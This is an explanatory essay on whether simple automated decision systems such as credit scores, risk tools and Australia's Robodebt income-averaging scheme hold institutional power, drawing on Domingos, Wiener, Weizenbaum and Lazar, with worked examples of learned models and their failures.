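# Whether unintelligent automated decision systems already hold institutional power

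## The claim that stupid machines already rule, and what it means to hold power

Pedro Domingos, a professor of computer science at the University of Washington, wrote in *The Master Algorithm* (2015) that the real trouble with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". He was contrasting this with the common fear that computers will become clever enough to seize control. His book is a popular introduction to machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs improve by finding patterns in data. He was referring to software that does ordinary work, such as ranking search results or choosing who receives a credit card offer. Governments, insurers, courts and lenders use related software when they decide who owes money to the state, whose medical care to pay for or whom to release before trial.

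Software is an automated decision system if its output determines, or helps determine, what an organisation does to a person. Some of these systems are very simple, and none needs to understand anything about the people it affects. People disagree about whether these systems hold power themselves or only serve the people who installed them, and the answer depends a good deal on what power means.

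### The sentence and its parts

Domingos used the line in speech before the book came out. UW CSE's *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of Artificial Intelligence*, his department's April 2015 notice, summarises a campus newspaper article in which he and Weld argued that people greatly exaggerate the danger of a machine takeover. They said that human thought draws on common sense and "multipurpose intelligence", while a machine stays within its programming and the goals people give it. They did consider some concerns valid: lost jobs, computers that misinterpret directions and, a long way off, "strong" AI that would need safeguards. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later repeated the book's wording in her own book, and Goodreads' *Artificial Intelligence Quotes* lists it among the lines readers saved from hers.

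Domingos used "stupid" to mean lacking common sense. In *Ten Myths About Machine Learning*, Domingos (2017) wrote that computers do many narrow tasks very well, but that no one really knew how to teach them the everyday understanding people take for granted. His 2018 Scientific American essay, *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them*, gives examples of what goes wrong. A program may mistake a person crossing the street for a windblown plastic bag. It may also follow an instruction too literally, which is why he advised readers to think twice before ordering a self-driving car to reach the airport on time at all costs. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since gone far beyond the AI he was describing, but his description still fits a formula that uses only a fixed list of facts about each benefit claimant.

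Domingos's evidence for a takeover is rather mild. The prologue of *The Master Algorithm* follows a reader through a day in which learning algorithms predict an air fare, help to pick stocks for mutual funds, find a place for lunch and decide to offer the credit card the reader uses that evening. Domingos told Worrall (2015), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Revolutionize Our Lives*, that machine learning also chooses people's search results and the posts they see on Facebook and Twitter. A poor restaurant recommendation does the diner little harm, and most of these uses fall well short of ruling the world. Decisions about credit matter more, as do decisions about parole supervision. Popular Science's *The Looming Threat of Artificial Unintelligence* reported in the same spring of 2015 that Maryland was already using algorithms to determine which parolees needed closer supervision. The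 article largely agreed with Domingos, predicting that the AI that hurts people will be "very, very dumb".

The claim also includes a remedy, which is to make the machines more intelligent. In the Scientific American essay, Domingos wrote of AI systems, "The more powerful we can make them, the better." He was confident because he believed AI has no will of its own. In his view, people set the goals, the goals stay the same as the program gets better at reaching them, and people check that the results are what they wanted. The central worry, on this view, is that the people who control AI will misuse it. SIAM News' *Machine Learning and the Prospect of a Master Algorithm* (2015), a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, agreed that computers will not form their own goals and enslave anyone, though Davis found the book's case for a single all-purpose learning algorithm incoherent.

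All this is hard to reconcile with the famous sentence. A tool that has no will, and that its owners direct and check, has not taken over anything; if anyone has, it is the owners. For the sentence to be true, the directing or the checking has to fail somewhere, and other writers have suggested how it might. According to a post in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals, people start to trust their decisions to algorithms that get them wrong. According to another column in the magazine, the cause is that people habitually overestimate the intelligence of narrow systems, assuming that a machine that beats everyone at the board game Go must be clever in other ways too. Michael Evans, whose review of the book appears in Rough Type's *Just Google it*, focused instead on those in power. He thought machine learning would let them manage individuals faster than the individuals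 could respond, which he called "the world we already have, but without recourse".

### Rules, learned models and general intelligence

A rule-based system applies instructions that people have written and learns nothing from data. A learned model is a formula with weights, which are numbers that determine how much each input counts. A learning algorithm sets those weights using past examples.

Checkers programs show the difference. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described two sorts of game-playing program. The simpler one gives fixed numerical weights to features of a position, such as the pieces gained or lost and their freedom to move, and plays the move that scores highest. People chose those weights, so the program is rule-based. The more advanced program periodically reviews the record of earlier games, works out which weighting of the same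 features would have best separated wins from losses, and plays on with the new weights. A similar procedure produces a credit score, with a borrower's income and past payments in place of the pieces and loans repaid in place of games won.

"Stupid" in Domingos's sentence is best read as lacking general intelligence, the ability to learn and reason across the full range of tasks that people can do. Both checkers programs are stupid in this sense, and so is a credit score, however accurate it may be at its one task.

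The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Automatic Authorities* (2024) that many of the same moral and political issues arise whether a system uses a deep neural network, a simple statistical regression or old-fashioned symbolic reasoning. He points to papers from 1988, 1996 and 2008 that criticized surveillance through data, diffuse accountability and power without due process. These papers were written well before current methods and are still relevant.

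### Two earlier warnings

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued in his article that people cannot always step in and correct a machine just because people made it. His main reason was that even machines that do not exceed human intelligence can work faster than people at a task, so that human criticism arrives long after it could have helped. By Wiener's account, checkers programs that learned became markedly better than the person who had programmed them after only 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and he concluded that they had escaped that person's fully effective control.

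An off switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but send back no information about where the limbs are, so the patient cannot stand up. His industrial example, which involves no intelligent machinery, is a bottle factory that its owner has programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

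Wiener and Domingos agree that a machine can do great damage without being smarter than people, but they disagree about the remedy. Wiener expected the danger to grow as machines improved, and he compared the wish for a brilliant and obedient machine to the slaveholder's wish for a brilliant and obedient slave. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", he wrote. He advised being quite sure of the purpose before starting a machine that nobody can interrupt in time.

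Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, objected on different grounds in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, parts of which Computers and People (1976) reprinted. He had watched people's reactions to ELIZA, a 1960s program that held conversations in the role of a psychotherapist. He argued that people ought not to give computers some tasks, even if computers can do them. He based this on a distinction, summarized in the Social Science Research Council's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, between deciding, a computation that someone can eventually program, and choosing, which is the product of judgment. The University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn’t do*, a set of teaching notes, gives law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning as examples of such tasks. It adds the more practical reason that large AI programs are incomprehensible. Even someone who knows how a chess computer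 works may not know why it made a particular move.

Weizenbaum would have objected to a smarter machine too, at least on the first of these grounds. If a court ought not to hand sentencing to a computer, it makes no difference how intelligent the computer is. The practical objection is easier to meet, since a better system might also explain its decisions better.

### What it means to have power over someone

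A decision-maker's intelligence and its power are separate. A speaker in a Big Think interview gave the example of people in the White House, where someone not especially bright may still hold a great deal of power and use it badly. He thought the same of current AI. But a formula, unlike a president, is not clearly the sort of thing that can hold power.

Philosophers distinguish "power to" from "power over". "Power to" is roughly ability, a resource that some people have more of than others. An illustrator gains more of it by using an image generator. "Power over" is a relation between two parties. In Lazar's example, Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do. She may affect his prospects directly by breaking his arm, change his options by threatening to break it unless he hands over his employer's secrets, or influence his beliefs and desires, perhaps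 by showing him evidence that society would gain if the secrets came out. Lazar calls computer systems "Automatic Authorities" when someone uses them to exercise power over others by substantially determining what people may know, what they may have and what their options will be.

Lazar measures power over people by its degree, scope and concentration. Degree is how substantial and robust the effects are, so power over whether someone lives or dies is greater in degree than power over which advertisements she sees. Automation can raise the degree of power without making any penalty harsher. A lender that can disable a car remotely as soon as a payment is late has more power over the borrower than one that must rely on slow and unreliable debt collection. Scope is the share of a person's life that the power reaches. Concentration is the number of people under one holder's power, and software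 increases it easily because one change to a program takes effect in every case at once.

Small effects can also add up. Lazar notes that in an evenly divided electorate, someone able to shift each voter by a fraction of a per cent has hardly any power over a given voter but a good deal over the voters as a group. This strengthens some of Domingos's milder examples, because a feed that nudges each reader slightly may matter more than its effect on any one reader suggests.

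The harder step is to say when the system itself, rather than its owner, is the one with power. Lazar offers a rough test. A very likely has power over B if:

- A can make a substantial difference to B,
- A could act differently, and
- no other agent effectively controls A.

A program that compares two income figures and issues a debt notice whenever they differ can affect people severely, so it meets the first condition. It fails the second because it can only issue what its formula gives. It normally fails the third too, because officials can rewrite the formula or switch the program off. Lazar concludes that such a program may be only a tool, and that the people subject to it are really subject to whoever put it in place.

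No person chose a learned system's weights, which come from its training, and the system may run at a speed and scale that its designers and operators cannot effectively control. In that case, Lazar suggests, perhaps the system itself exercises power. He adds that this would not make it conscious or a moral agent.

Learning alone is not enough for a system to pass the test, though. Many organisations train a model once and then leave its weights fixed, after which it turns the same inputs into the same output as rigidly as any hand-written rule. It is not obvious in what sense such a model could do otherwise. An official may also be able to switch it off quickly. The cases Lazar finds clear are chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which is awkward for Domingos because they are among the least stupid programs in use. On this test, it is easier to say that a system holds power the more capable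 it is, and simple systems look more like instruments.

Several of the hardest cases fall between a machine holding power and a person holding it. Suppose an organisation applies a fixed rule to hundreds of thousands of people, and nobody there is looking at what it does to them. The rule does not pass the test because it cannot do otherwise, yet in practice no person has effective control of it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, raised a similar worry in Popular Science, though about a learned system. He imagined that many people fail to get a loan offer because an algorithm has picked up on their use of a mostly African-American social network, though nobody involved intended this. The law usually requires fault before anyone is compensated, and Calo said that here there might be "a lot of victims without perpetrators".

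### Power through an institution and power over it

"Institutional power" can mean two things, and Domingos's sentence is ambiguous between them. In the first sense, an organisation uses software to exercise power over the people it deals with, as in Robodebt, the Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts from averaged income. The software makes the agency's power cheaper and faster to use, and the agency may remain entirely in charge.

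Software can also constrain the institution that uses it by limiting what its staff and leaders can do. Lawyers use the term "technological management" for controlling people by making unwanted behaviour technically impossible instead of punishing it. Lazar applies the term to customers of digital services, but it describes office work just as well. If a form has no field for an exception, the caseworker cannot make one. If an agency has dismissed the staff who did assessments by hand, its director can still order the system shut off, but the agency will then have no way to process claims.

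Only this second sense is close to a takeover, and it is a matter of degree. A program may bind a clerk completely, a manager somewhat and a minister not at all. When a public body buys its software from a company, some of the power that these limits take from staff may go to the company's executives, who did not have to win an election or a court appointment.

### Five questions for every case

These distinctions come down to five questions that one can put to any automated decision system.

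1. Does the output change what happens to the person? The comparison is with what the organisation would have done to the same person without it. If a judge never looks at a score, the score has no power over the defendant, whatever the brochure promised. If an agency posts a demand for money as soon as the software produces one, the effect is plain.

2. Can staff override it, and do they? An override is a staff member's departure from the system's output in a particular case. Permission on paper proves little. Staff may lack the time or the information to disagree, or may fear having to justify it, and people in any case tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency known as automation bias. The number of actual overrides is better evidence than the manual, although a low number may also mean that the system is usually right.

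3. Can the person contest the decision in time? Lazar argues that even power used for good ends must follow proper procedure, so that people can learn the reasons for a decision and challenge it. Timing matters as much as the formal right. A patient who wins an appeal after leaving hospital may get the money back, but the treatment did not happen.

4. Do leaders have effective control? That means the practical ability to see what the system does and to change or stop it, and Wiener's patient with ataxia is a reminder that the seeing can fail while the off switch works perfectly. The phrase has a legal history as well. As Calo explained, a commander answers for the war crimes of subordinates only if the commander had effective control over them. Leaders therefore have a motive to deny that they had it. An executive who could have asked for the error figures and chose not to had more control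 than one whom the software's supplier refused to tell.

5. Would a more capable system have avoided the harm? This puts Domingos's remedy to the test. Where a program misread someone's circumstances in a way that any sensible clerk would have noticed, a better program might well have helped. Where the organisation wanted the wrong thing, more capability could make matters worse. Wiener's bottle factory could go either way: a machine with common sense might have noticed that nobody was buying the bottles, or it might have found a way to make even more of them.

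## How one learning method comes to be used in many institutions

Institutions as different as a bank, a benefits office and a criminal court may rank people with the same kind of formula. *The Master Algorithm* explains well how this is possible. In it, Domingos also makes a much bolder proposal, that one learning algorithm could discover all knowledge from data. That proposal needs a separate test, because a method can work in almost any field even if none of the programs it produces understands anything.

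### Programming, learning and five schools

In ordinary programming, a person writes a procedure, and the computer applies it to data to produce an output. In machine learning, the computer takes in data and the outputs people want, and it produces the procedure. Domingos's lecture slides, *Machine Learning and Intelligence*, use the same diagram for both, with the labels for procedure and output swapped.

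People still make important choices before the learning starts. In *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, Domingos divides every learning algorithm into a representation (the kinds of formula it can produce), an evaluation (the measure of how good a formula is) and an optimisation (the search for the best one). If the representation does not allow the right formula, the algorithm cannot find it, however much data it has.

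Domingos sorts researchers into five schools, each with its own general-purpose method.

- Symbolists use inverse deduction. Ordinary deduction goes from "Socrates is human" and "humans are mortal" to "Socrates is mortal". Inverse deduction starts with the two statements about Socrates and looks for the general rule that would connect them.
- Connectionists build neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by weights, and train them by backpropagation. The algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer, then works back through the layers and adjusts each weight according to its effect on the error.
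- Evolutionaries use genetic programming. They keep a population of small programs, test them all, and recombine and mutate the best ones to make the next generation.
- Bayesians give each hypothesis a probability and revise it by the rules of probability as evidence comes in.
- Analogizers judge a new case by its similarity to old ones. Their leading method, the support vector machine, keeps only the past examples that matter for drawing the line between one class and another.

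### Could one algorithm learn everything?

Domingos hypothesizes that all knowledge, including knowledge nobody has yet, can be derived from data by "a single, universal learning algorithm". He thinks it would help to cure cancer. He expects it to combine all five methods rather than be any one of them. In *Why the Future of Machine Learning Is a Master Algorithm*, an interview with Patel, he conceded that there are reasons for and against the idea and that "we're only going to find out if I'm right by trying".

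Some mathematical results support him. The simplest method of learning by analogy, nearest neighbour, finds the past case most like the new one and copies its answer. As Domingos recounts, Tom Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, with enough data, this method makes at most twice as many errors as the best possible classifier. If noise in the data makes an error rate of 1 per cent unavoidable, nearest neighbour will get no more than 2 per cent of cases wrong. Neural networks have a different guarantee. A network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as desired, provided it has enough units and their response function is not a polynomial.

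Both results are weaker than they seem. The theorem about neural networks shows that suitable weights exist, but according to *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026), it does not establish how many units a task needs, whether training will find the weights or whether the trained network will work on new cases. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper, makes much the same objection. "Enough data" can also be an impossible amount. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each person allow about a million combinations, and each further fact doubles that number. With 100 facts, a trillion examples would cover roughly a billionth of a billionth of the possibilities.

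The best-known objection in principle comes from the "no free lunch" theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a program that predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Three mornings allow eight possible histories. A program that always predicts "tasty" makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last, so on average it is wrong half the time. Every other possible program has the same tally, including those that learn from the earlier mornings.

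For yes-or-no questions, no algorithm does better than guessing on unseen cases if every possible way of labelling those cases counts equally. Domingos explains why in a passage that the book site Babelio reproduces. For any world in which an algorithm does well, one can construct another with the same past data and all the unseen labels flipped, where the algorithm does equally badly. Wolpert's point was that nobody can show one algorithm to be better than another without assuming something about the world, not that all algorithms are equally good in practice.

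Domingos replied that real problems are not a random draw from all the mathematically possible ones. Similar cases tend to have similar outcomes, and most outcomes depend on a limited number of things. Wolpert answered that anyone who relies on such regularities must justify believing in them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald apply the same demand to Wolpert, since treating all labellings as equally likely is also an assumption. It amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because past cases would then carry no information about future ones. They keep a weaker claim that does not need this assumption: any algorithm that works from data alone fails in some situation where another algorithm succeeds.

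Read literally, the hypothesis is false, because no algorithm can derive all knowledge from data alone. Domingos more or less accepts this, since he wrote in the same article that every learner needs some built-in knowledge or assumptions. The hypothesis can still be read as a bet that a few very general assumptions will be enough for everything people want to know. Ernest Davis called the arguments for this bet incoherent in his SIAM News review. For instance, Domingos takes the uniform structure of the brain's cortex as evidence for a single algorithm, but he would also accept a program that runs many different algorithms and combines their votes as a master algorithm.

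Since 2020, large neural networks have made it look more likely that one learning method can work for many problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, note that researchers once built separate kinds of program for images and for language, and now use a few network designs for both. The main one is the transformer, which is also the design behind large language models. They argue that this works because real data contain simple patterns and neural networks tend to learn simple patterns. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that would output the data. Real datasets can usually be produced by a short program, though almost all conceivable datasets cannot. In one experiment, the researchers turned tables about airline delays and clicks into images and gave them to networks designed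 for computer vision. The networks learned from these images well enough for the researchers to prove limits on their error in new cases.

One family of learners works across very different fields, but it comes from the connectionists rather than from the merger of schools that Domingos expected. Its bias toward simple patterns is the kind of built-in assumption that the surviving theorem requires.

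Domingos (2025) continues to work on the merger in *Tensor Logic*, which proposes a programming language with only one kind of statement, an equation between tensors (arrays of numbers). The language is based on the observation that a logical rule is nearly the same thing as a common operation on arrays. For example, Ann is Carl's aunt if she is the sister of one of his parents. If "sister" and "parent" are tables of ones and zeros, a program can apply this rule by multiplying the "sister" entry for Ann and each possible parent by the "parent" entry for that parent and Carl, then adding up the results. Ann is his aunt if the total is above zero. An equation of the same form describes a layer of a neural network when learned weights replace the ones and zeros.

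Domingos also writes support vector machines and Bayesian models in this notation, so it covers all of his five schools except genetic programming. Someone must still choose the equations and what to optimise, so the shared notation is not yet a universal learner. In *Implementing Tensor Logic*, Shah and Zadrozny (2026) tested the idea on material far simpler than cancer research, such as biblical family trees and the geography of countries.

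### The same formula for a lender, a benefits office and a court

Institutions can share a learning method without a master algorithm. They can all use logistic regression, one of the simplest learned models, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

Suppose a lender wants to predict who will default within a year, and that a learning algorithm has produced these weights (the numbers are invented):

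total = −3.0 + 0.8 × missed payments last year + 0.04 × percentage of income spent on debt − 0.1 × years in current job

An applicant has missed two payments, spends 35 per cent of her income on debt and has held her job for four years. Her total is −3.0 + 1.6 + 1.4 − 0.4 = −0.4. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−total), where e is about 2.718, converts this total into a risk score of 0.40, or a 40 per cent chance of default.

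The algorithm finds the weights from the records of past borrowers. It starts with arbitrary weights, computes each borrower's probability of default, and compares it with the label, which is 1 for a borrower who defaulted and 0 for one who repaid. If a past borrower with this applicant's record defaulted, 40 per cent was too low, so the algorithm shifts the weights slightly to raise the probability for people with such records. It repeats this across all the records until no further change improves the overall fit.

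The threshold depends on the lender's finances. If the lender earns $250 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $1,000 on a default, it breaks even when the chance of default is 20 per cent, because 0.8 × 250 equals 0.2 × 1,000. This applicant's risk is higher, so the lender refuses her. With no missed payments, her total would have been −2.0 and her risk about 12 per cent, and she would have got the loan. A lender that earned $1,000 on each repaid loan and lost the same amount on a default would set its threshold at 50 per cent and accept her with the same score.

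Other organisations can use the procedure without changing a line of the learning code. They only need different records and a different label, as in these invented examples:

| Organisation | Inputs | Label in past cases | Action above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | Missed payments, share of income spent on debt, years in job | Default within a year | Refuse the loan |
| Benefits office | Late changes to the claim, gap between stated and taxed income, months on benefit | Investigators found fraud | Open an investigation |
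| Court | Earlier arrests, missed court dates, age | New arrest or missed court date within two years | Advise the judge against release |

In another passage on Babelio, Domingos gives the example of Naive Bayes, an algorithm that fits in one short equation. It can learn to diagnose an illness from patient records and is also widely used to filter spam.

With some newer software, users don't even have to train a model. TabPFN is a transformer that its developers trained on millions of artificial tables. A user gives it a table of past cases with known outcomes, and it predicts the outcomes of new cases in one pass, without changing its weights. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a lender can apply it to loan portfolios of different sizes that record different facts about borrowers, though its predictions may be less accurate if the data on real borrowers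 differ from the artificial tables. *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (2026) mentions biomedical prediction as another use and notes that older methods based on decision trees remain strong competitors.

Logistic regression can fit a formula to almost any table of data, but that does not make it generally intelligent, because each fitted formula does only one job. If someone entered a defendant's three numbers into the lender's formula, it would return a meaningless probability. The people who chose the inputs, the label and the threshold did the general reasoning needed to apply the method in different fields.

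### How an accurate model makes bad decisions

A model learns to predict a label, which is often only a proxy for what the organisation cares about. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists examples. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their records show who was arrested. Allegheny County, in Pennsylvania, wants to know which children are at risk of maltreatment, but its screening tool predicts foster care placements and repeated referrals to the authorities.

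Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described the best-known case in Science in 2019. American health systems were using a risk score to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. Wang and colleagues identify the product as Optum's ImpactPro. The score was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the model was trained to predict the cost of their care. Because Black patients had less access to care, health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. The model could therefore predict costs well and still give a Black patient the same score as a healthier white patient. Obermeyer's team calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

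The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined costs with measures of health. In a test on national data, the new label reduced their measure of the bias by 84 per cent. A more powerful learning algorithm trained on the old label would have predicted costs more precisely but would not have achieved this reduction, which counts against Domingos's view that the remedy for stupid machines is smarter ones. It is less clear how much practice changed. Wang and colleagues, who chose only systems still in use, included ImpactPro in 2023 and listed its label as healthcare costs.

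When an outcome is rare, most of the cases a model flags can be false alarms, even if the label is perfect. Suppose 1 per cent of 100,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and a model flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of the honest ones. It catches 900 of the 1,000 frauds but also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 honest claims, so about 85 per cent of the 5,850 flagged claims are honest. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here, because the model classifies about 95 per cent of claims correctly, while a program that never flagged any would classify 99 per cent correctly.

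The office can raise the threshold, but it will then miss more fraud. If the stricter setting catches half the frauds and flags 0.5 per cent of honest claimants, the list shrinks to 995 people, of whom 495 are honest, and 500 frauds go undetected. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to people on the list. Honest claimants face some delay and worry if an investigator reads each file first, but they lose their income if the office stops payments automatically.

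The share of true cases also varies from place to place. If only 0.1 per cent of claims were fraudulent, the original model would be wrong about 98 per cent of the people it flagged. The Public Safety Assessment, a score for defendants awaiting trial, has had a similar problem. Its developers used 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions, but Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use the score, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data. The thresholds in those places are badly wrong, and courts detain too many people.

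Many organisations see outcomes only for the people they selected. Upstart, an online lending company, has default records for people who received loans but not for those who were turned down. If a lender wrongly refuses a whole group of reliable borrowers, it never sees that they would have repaid, and the mistakes don't appear in its error rate. Fraud offices have a similar problem because they mostly find fraud where they look for it. A lender could test its decisions by approving a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally reject, but it would have to bear the losses.

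Earlier decisions can distort the records in less obvious ways. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk of readmission. Their risk was lower because hospitals tended to put them in intensive care, where they received better treatment. A hospital that relied on the prediction to give these patients less care would have removed the cause of their lower risk.

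Patterns also change after training ends. Upstart warns that its models may not predict loan performance accurately in a bad economy. People also adapt by filling a résumé with words from the job advertisement or opening store credit cards to improve a credit score. These tactics make the inputs less informative and favour applicants who know how the system works. Retraining on recent cases helps, but a lender whose model predicts default over several years must wait that long for the outcomes of recent loans.

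### The case against prediction, and the human alternative

Wang, Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan think such failures are typical. They use "predictive optimization" for systems that meet three conditions: they use machine learning, they predict a future outcome, and an organisation uses the predictions to make decisions about individuals. A college does this if it trains a model to predict applicants' first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions. A college that admits everyone above a certain test score does not, because its rule was not learned from data. Nor does one that trains a model to imitate its admissions officers, because the model copies past judgments instead of predicting an outcome.

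They went through 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and chose eight important ones, in areas including lending, hiring, child welfare and health. They then checked each for seven flaws, which include the limits of prediction itself as well as the problems with labels, shifting data and strategic behaviour. The health software company Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who develops the condition above a random one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. A 2021 study put the figure at 0.63, and by then hundreds of hospitals had the tool.

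Another of the seven is that a correct prediction may not lead to a good decision. A college may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but extra tutoring will not keep her if she is leaving to move to another city. A decision can also help cause the outcome the model predicted. Higher bail can make reoffending more likely, and a higher interest rate makes a loan harder to repay.

The researchers found some evidence of every flaw in every system. They concluded that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to justify them before use, rather than critics having to prove harm afterwards. The abstract of the journal version, *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), makes the narrower claim that predictive optimization fails on its own terms.

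Much of the evidence for several systems is partial, meaning it comes from a closely related application or from the researchers' own analysis. For Velogica, a life insurance model, all of it is partial. The researchers also chose the eight systems for their importance rather than at random. The survey shows that the flaws are common in prominent systems, but it can't show how much harm the flaws cause or how the same organisations would have performed without a model.

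That last gap supports the best reply, that algorithms should be compared with human judgement rather than with perfection. Wang and colleagues themselves set out the case that human decisions are inconsistent, expensive and often biased, and need not rest on any stated goal. Research on this dates back to at least 1928, when a report cited in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) examined what determined success or failure on parole in Illinois. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies comparing experts with formulas. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly better in only a few studies. Some economists have since argued that algorithms could also improve on judges' decisions.

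Several of these flaws affect human decision-makers just as much. A loan officer never sees how rejected applicants would have repaid, and a fraud investigator who is wrong about 5 per cent of honest claimants also falsely suspects 4,950 of them. One difference is that a hundred loan officers make different mistakes, so an applicant refused by one may succeed with another, whereas a single formula makes the same mistake in every branch that uses it.

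Institutions also have options besides relying entirely on human judgment or on complex machine learning. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) describes systems that pass some cases to a person and leave the rest to the model. Wang and colleagues suggest using simple published formulas, which are about as accurate as machine learning across a range of tasks, or holding a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. The credit scoring company FICO kept its simpler regression models after finding that complex ones did only slightly better.

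The reply is strongest where the label is close to what the organisation wants, as with loan repayment, and where someone has tested people and the model on the same cases. It is much weaker for a system like ImpactPro. The formula might well beat doctors at predicting next year's medical bills, but that would not show which is better at finding the patients who need help.

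## Robodebt: a simple calculation applied to hundreds of thousands of people

Robodebt is the popular name for a programme through which the Australian government, between 2015 and 2019, told hundreds of thousands of people that they had been overpaid welfare benefits and had to repay the excess. The system was rule-based, and its central step was dividing one number by another. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, later established in detail how the programme worked and who knew what.

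### From a tax record to a debt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings, and the benefit shrinks once these pass a set amount. Employers separately report each worker's pay to the tax office, but they may give a single total for the whole financial year. The Department of Human Services combined the two records, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

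1. The department obtained the employers' figures from the tax office.
2. Its software compared them with the income the recipient had declared.
3. If the two differed, the department sent a letter telling the recipient to go online and explain.
4. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights it covered. A full year has 26.
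5. Wherever this average was more than the recipient could earn without losing benefit, the software counted an overpayment. The department then demanded the money, and could add a 10 per cent penalty.

People could harm their own case by agreeing with the figure. Many confirmed it because it was their income for the year, and the department did not warn them that it would then spread the money over fortnights in which they had earned nothing.

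Suppose a student can earn $400 a fortnight before her benefit is reduced, and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that (these numbers are invented). For half the year she earns $1,000 a fortnight and claims no benefit. For the other 13 fortnights she has no work, claims benefit and correctly declares no income, so she owes nothing.

Her employer has reported 13 × $1,000 = $13,000, which the software averages over 26 fortnights to get $500 per fortnight. This is $100 above the free amount, so the software treats each of her payments as 0.5 × $100 = $50 too high. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of $650, or $715 with the penalty.

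The calculation would produce the same $650 for anyone who had the same annual income and spent 13 fortnights on benefit without declaring any earnings:

| When the student earned the $13,000 | Actual income per fortnight on benefit | Real overpayment | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only before claiming | $0 | $0 | $650 |
| Evenly through the year | $500 | $650 | $650 |
| Only while on benefit | $1,000 | $3,900 | $650 |

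Averaging is accurate only for the steady earner, and it would recover just a sixth of what the last student owes. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explained on Austaxpolicy that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings, particularly students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year. He had warned about averaging in 2017, and his reaction at the time, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, was "they can't possibly have done that".

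Human Services had evidence that averaging was inaccurate before Robodebt started. In a 2014 analysis, just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand, according to a government summary of the inquiry's findings that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released. The method almost never gave the correct amount, but the figure includes small differences and errors in either direction, so it does not mean that 95 per cent of people owed nothing.

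### What the department automated and what it removed

The department had compared its records with tax data for years, but it treated a discrepancy only as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the difference remained unexplained, required the employer to supply more exact pay information. Staff seldom used averaging, and usually only when the recipient agreed that it matched their real income.

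Under Robodebt, the department stopped making these checks with employers and treated the tax figure as enough to establish a debt. It planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years. After the full online launch in September 2016, it sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its staff had previously reviewed in a year. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the online phase.

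The change also reversed the burden of proof. The department had previously had to gather evidence that a debt existed, but now the recipient had to prove that it did not, sometimes with pay records from five years earlier. The department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had gone out of business. Some former recipients had moved house, never saw the letter, and first heard of the debt from a debt collector.

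About 60 per cent of people in the 2015 pilot did not respond to the department, so officials could have predicted that averaging would become the normal method. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

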